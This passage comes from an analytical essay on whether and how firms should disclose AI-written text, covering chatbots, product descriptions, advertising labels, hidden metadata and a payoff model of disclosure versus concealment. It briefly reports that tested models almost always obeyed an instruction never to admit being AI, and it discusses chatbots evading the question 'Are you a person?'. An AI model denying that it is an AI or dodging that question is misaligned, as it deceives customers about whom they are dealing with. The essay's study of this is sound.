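A disclosure rule that covers only conversations misses people who rely on a person having written or checked other kinds of text, such as a patient reading an unchecked AI translation of a medicine leaflet. It also lets firms avoid disclosing AI use in letters, such as a warm apology signed by an owner who never saw the complaint.

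Another weakness of the IAB's broader test is that advertisers apply it to themselves. PPC Land reports that 82% of advertisers believe consumers feel positive about AI-generated advertisements, but only 45% of the younger consumers surveyed do. A firm that misjudges how its customers feel may also misjudge what misleads them. Unlike European law, the IAB exempts from disclosure an authorised AI copy of a celebrity's voice reading a scripted endorsement, on the grounds that audiences recognise a paid message.

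This norm leads to the same answers as the reliance view in the shop's three cases. People who think accurate content needs no disclosure could also accept it, because their best arguments, about copywriters and spell-checkers, do not apply well to an AI that answers by itself.

### Answering truthfully when asked

All three positions can accept a duty to answer truthfully, because a false answer would violate the assumption that everything the shop tells people is accurate. Utah law imposes this duty on ordinary businesses, and it places almost no burden on an honest shop.

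A rule that requires disclosure only on request protects only people who think to ask, and Zhu and Molnar's experiment suggests that few do. A chatbot can also dodge the question without lying. "I'm part of the returns team" might be true in some sense, but most customers would take it to mean they were talking to a person.

Whether a chatbot lies depends partly on the company that trained its model. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a revision of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revised Spec is organised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Read naturally, that rules out a chatbot claiming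 to be human.

OpenAI lets developers, the firms that build products on its models, direct their own applications within limits it sets. A developer can have good reasons to give a chatbot a name and a manner of speaking. The important difference is whether the user has agreed to the pretence. Someone who asks a model to play a detective isn't deceived when it claims to be one, but a customer who reaches a chatbot called "Jane" hasn't agreed to any pretence.

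In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the new version similar in practice to the old one. He contrasts the spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. A rule is easy to test, because a shop can ask its chatbot "Are you a person?" a hundred times and count the false answers. The chatbot has to rely on character in situations no rule covers, such as when a customer apologises for bothering it on a Sunday but never asks whether it is a person.

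Neither kind of document guarantees what a model will do once a shop gives it instructions. The models Gausen and colleagues tested almost always obeyed an order never to admit to being AI. A shop that wanted a lying chatbot could also download a freely available model and retrain it.

### Saying who checked it and who answers for it

Google's advice to websites focuses more on quality and responsibility than on AI. Google (2023) told publishers to aim for original, high-quality content made for people, however they produce it, and suggested considering who made it, how and why. Wordtracker's *Google Search guidance on AI-generated content* lists some of the questions under "who", including whether a page carries a byline where readers might expect one. Readers don't expect a byline on a rucksack description, so the advice doesn't call for one there.

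According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Generative AI Mentions In Google's Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, Google also tells the people who rate its search results that the use of generative AI doesn't by itself determine a page's rating.

Google warns that using AI to generate many pages without adding value for users may break its spam policy. The shop's 3,000 overnight descriptions could all be correct and still be at risk if they only reword specification sheets that every rival also has. An AI label wouldn't reduce that risk, but it might help if an employee added what she noticed when she packed the bag.

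A notice about review protects the reader's interest in accuracy better than an AI label does, as the example of 1,000 descriptions showed. It also tells the reader whom to complain to, as the EU's exemption for reviewed text requires. The IAB holds that an advertiser can't delegate responsibility for disclosure.

An honest shop would have to check its descriptions. At five minutes a page, 3,000 descriptions would take one employee 250 hours, or about six weeks. But the notice needn't mention AI. The owner from Izmir could write "I have sold bags for twenty years and checked every figure on this page", which is true and gives customers no reason to mark her down for her English or her software.

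Customers can't check the claim. An inspector could ask who opened each page and for how long, but a shop that expected the question could falsify its records.

Webb-Davies could accept most of this norm, since she already holds that whoever signs a text answers for it. The reliance view needs the norm to handle the medicine leaflet. People who think disclosure is owed will say that the norm leaves out customers who object to the use of AI itself, even when a person has carefully checked the output. In the chat, telling customers about review effectively tells them that AI is involved.

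### Marking content for machines only

Shops that list products through Google Merchant Center, which supplies Google with product data, already have to tell Google when AI wrote a product description. Google's *AI-generated content* requires them to submit the description through a separate "structured description" field and mark it there as created by generative AI. A similar field exists for titles. The rule applies even to a plain list of features such as weight and pockets, but it doesn't put a notice on the shop's own page.

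Recording AI authorship without a visible label seems to have large benefits and few drawbacks. Shops lose no trust among shoppers who never see the record, and researchers and regulators could learn how much product text comes from AI. If the records were public, shoppers who boycott firms that use AI could set their browsers to hide pages with AI text, and nobody else would have to look at a label. However, the EU's code of practice lets suppliers restrict the detectors for marked text to experts, so the records might not be public.

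The Merchant Center rule also relies on the shop's honesty. Google's *Description and structured description* explains that if a shop uses the structured field but leaves the source value blank, Google treats the text as not AI-generated. If the shop fills in both the ordinary title and the structured one, Google uses only the ordinary one, according to its *Title and structured title*. A shop that forgets to disclose AI-generated text therefore looks the same as one that had a person write it.

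The IAB's framework asks advertisers to record in a file's metadata whether the AI use was serious enough to need a label and whether they applied one. Decisions not to label usually leave no trace, so this record would let an auditor question them. However, the metadata is lost when someone re-saves, compresses or screenshots the file, as the framework acknowledges.

Rijo explains that platforms read the hidden marks in advertisements and can turn them into visible labels. A shop's customers may therefore see a disclosure that the shop expected to stay hidden. Google automatically flags pictures and videos made with its own advertising tools, whatever the advertiser declares, and since July 2026 viewers have been able to open a panel called "How this ad was made".

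People who think accurate content needs no disclosure can accept hidden marking. People who hold the other two positions can accept it only alongside another measure, because the customer in a chat can't see it.

### When honest publishers pay and others don't

All these norms except the duty to answer truthfully call for publishers to volunteer information, and following some of them reduces trust. If customers penalise shops that label their AI text and can't recognise unlabelled AI text, each shop does better by not disclosing, even if all of them would prefer that everyone disclosed.

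Economists' standard argument for voluntary disclosure as a solution fails here because a shop that uses AI can also print "written by people", and most customers don't notice when a shop says nothing. The argument is that shops with human copywriters would advertise the fact, customers would learn to assume that the other shops use AI, and those shops would then have nothing left to hide.

Voluntary disclosures can also mislead. *Unspectacular Feed*, a study of how social media creators credit AI, found that one creator had ticked "audio cleanup" for three posts that contained only images. This may have been carelessness, but the study warns that someone could gain credibility for openness by admitting only that they used AI to remove a small object from a picture, when AI had generated the whole picture.

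Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, built a mathematical model of a platform such as YouTube, where creators choose between making content themselves and using AI. If the platform requires labels, those who use AI then choose whether to comply. Let *v* be what an AI-made item earns without a label and *f* the share of that value it keeps once viewers see a label. The platform catches a concealed item with probability β, and the item then keeps only a share *k* of its labelled value and incurs a fine *p*. Leaving out the platform's commission and the cost of production, which don't affect this choice, the creator earns

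disclosing: *f v*

concealing: (1 − β) *v* + β (*f k v* − *p*)

Suppose an item is worth 100 and a label lowers its value by 20%, so *f* = 0.8. With β = 0.6 and *k* = 0.8, the values Wu and colleagues use in their illustrations, disclosing earns 80 and concealing earns 78.4 before any fine, so disclosing is slightly better. If β, the chance of being caught, is only 10%, which is below the range their model allows but closer to a shop's situation, concealing earns 96.4. Disclosure would then be worthwhile only if the fine exceeded 164, more than one and a half times the item's value.

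The model compares mandatory labelling with a platform that requires no labels and relies on its own detector. It doesn't consider purely voluntary labels. Wu and colleagues find that:

- mandatory labelling always increases transparency and always lowers creators' total profit;
- it raises the platform's profit only when AI content is moderately good and moderately cheap to make;
- it improves the average quality of content if AI's work is worse than people's, and can reduce it if AI's work is better, because it discourages creators from using the better tool;
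- once AI content is good enough, the platform does best by setting the fine at zero, even with the labelling rule still in place.

The last result suggests that a platform shouldn't be left to enforce its own rule. Valve takes a commission on games whether or not their developers fill in the form honestly, so it has little reason to check carefully.

Some of the model's assumptions favour labelling and others don't. It assumes that the platform clears human work wrongly flagged by its detector at no cost to the creator, which photographers on Meta's platforms would dispute. It also assumes that viewers neither become suspicious of unlabelled items nor put extra trust in them. It defines "quality" as whatever attracts viewers, so its profits don't account for viewers' interest in knowing who made what they watch. Someone could accept every result and still think disclosure is owed, because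 a result about what disclosure costs doesn't show that nobody owes it.

The formula also suggests that a disclosure rule would be easier to enforce for the shop's chat than for its product pages. An inspector can open the chat, see whether there is a notice and ask the software supplier whether an AI is answering. If that makes detection nearly certain, concealing earns 64 minus the fine and disclosing earns 80, so disclosing earns more even without a fine. To check the product pages, she would need the shop's own logs, and she would have to get them from someone who had already chosen not to disclose.
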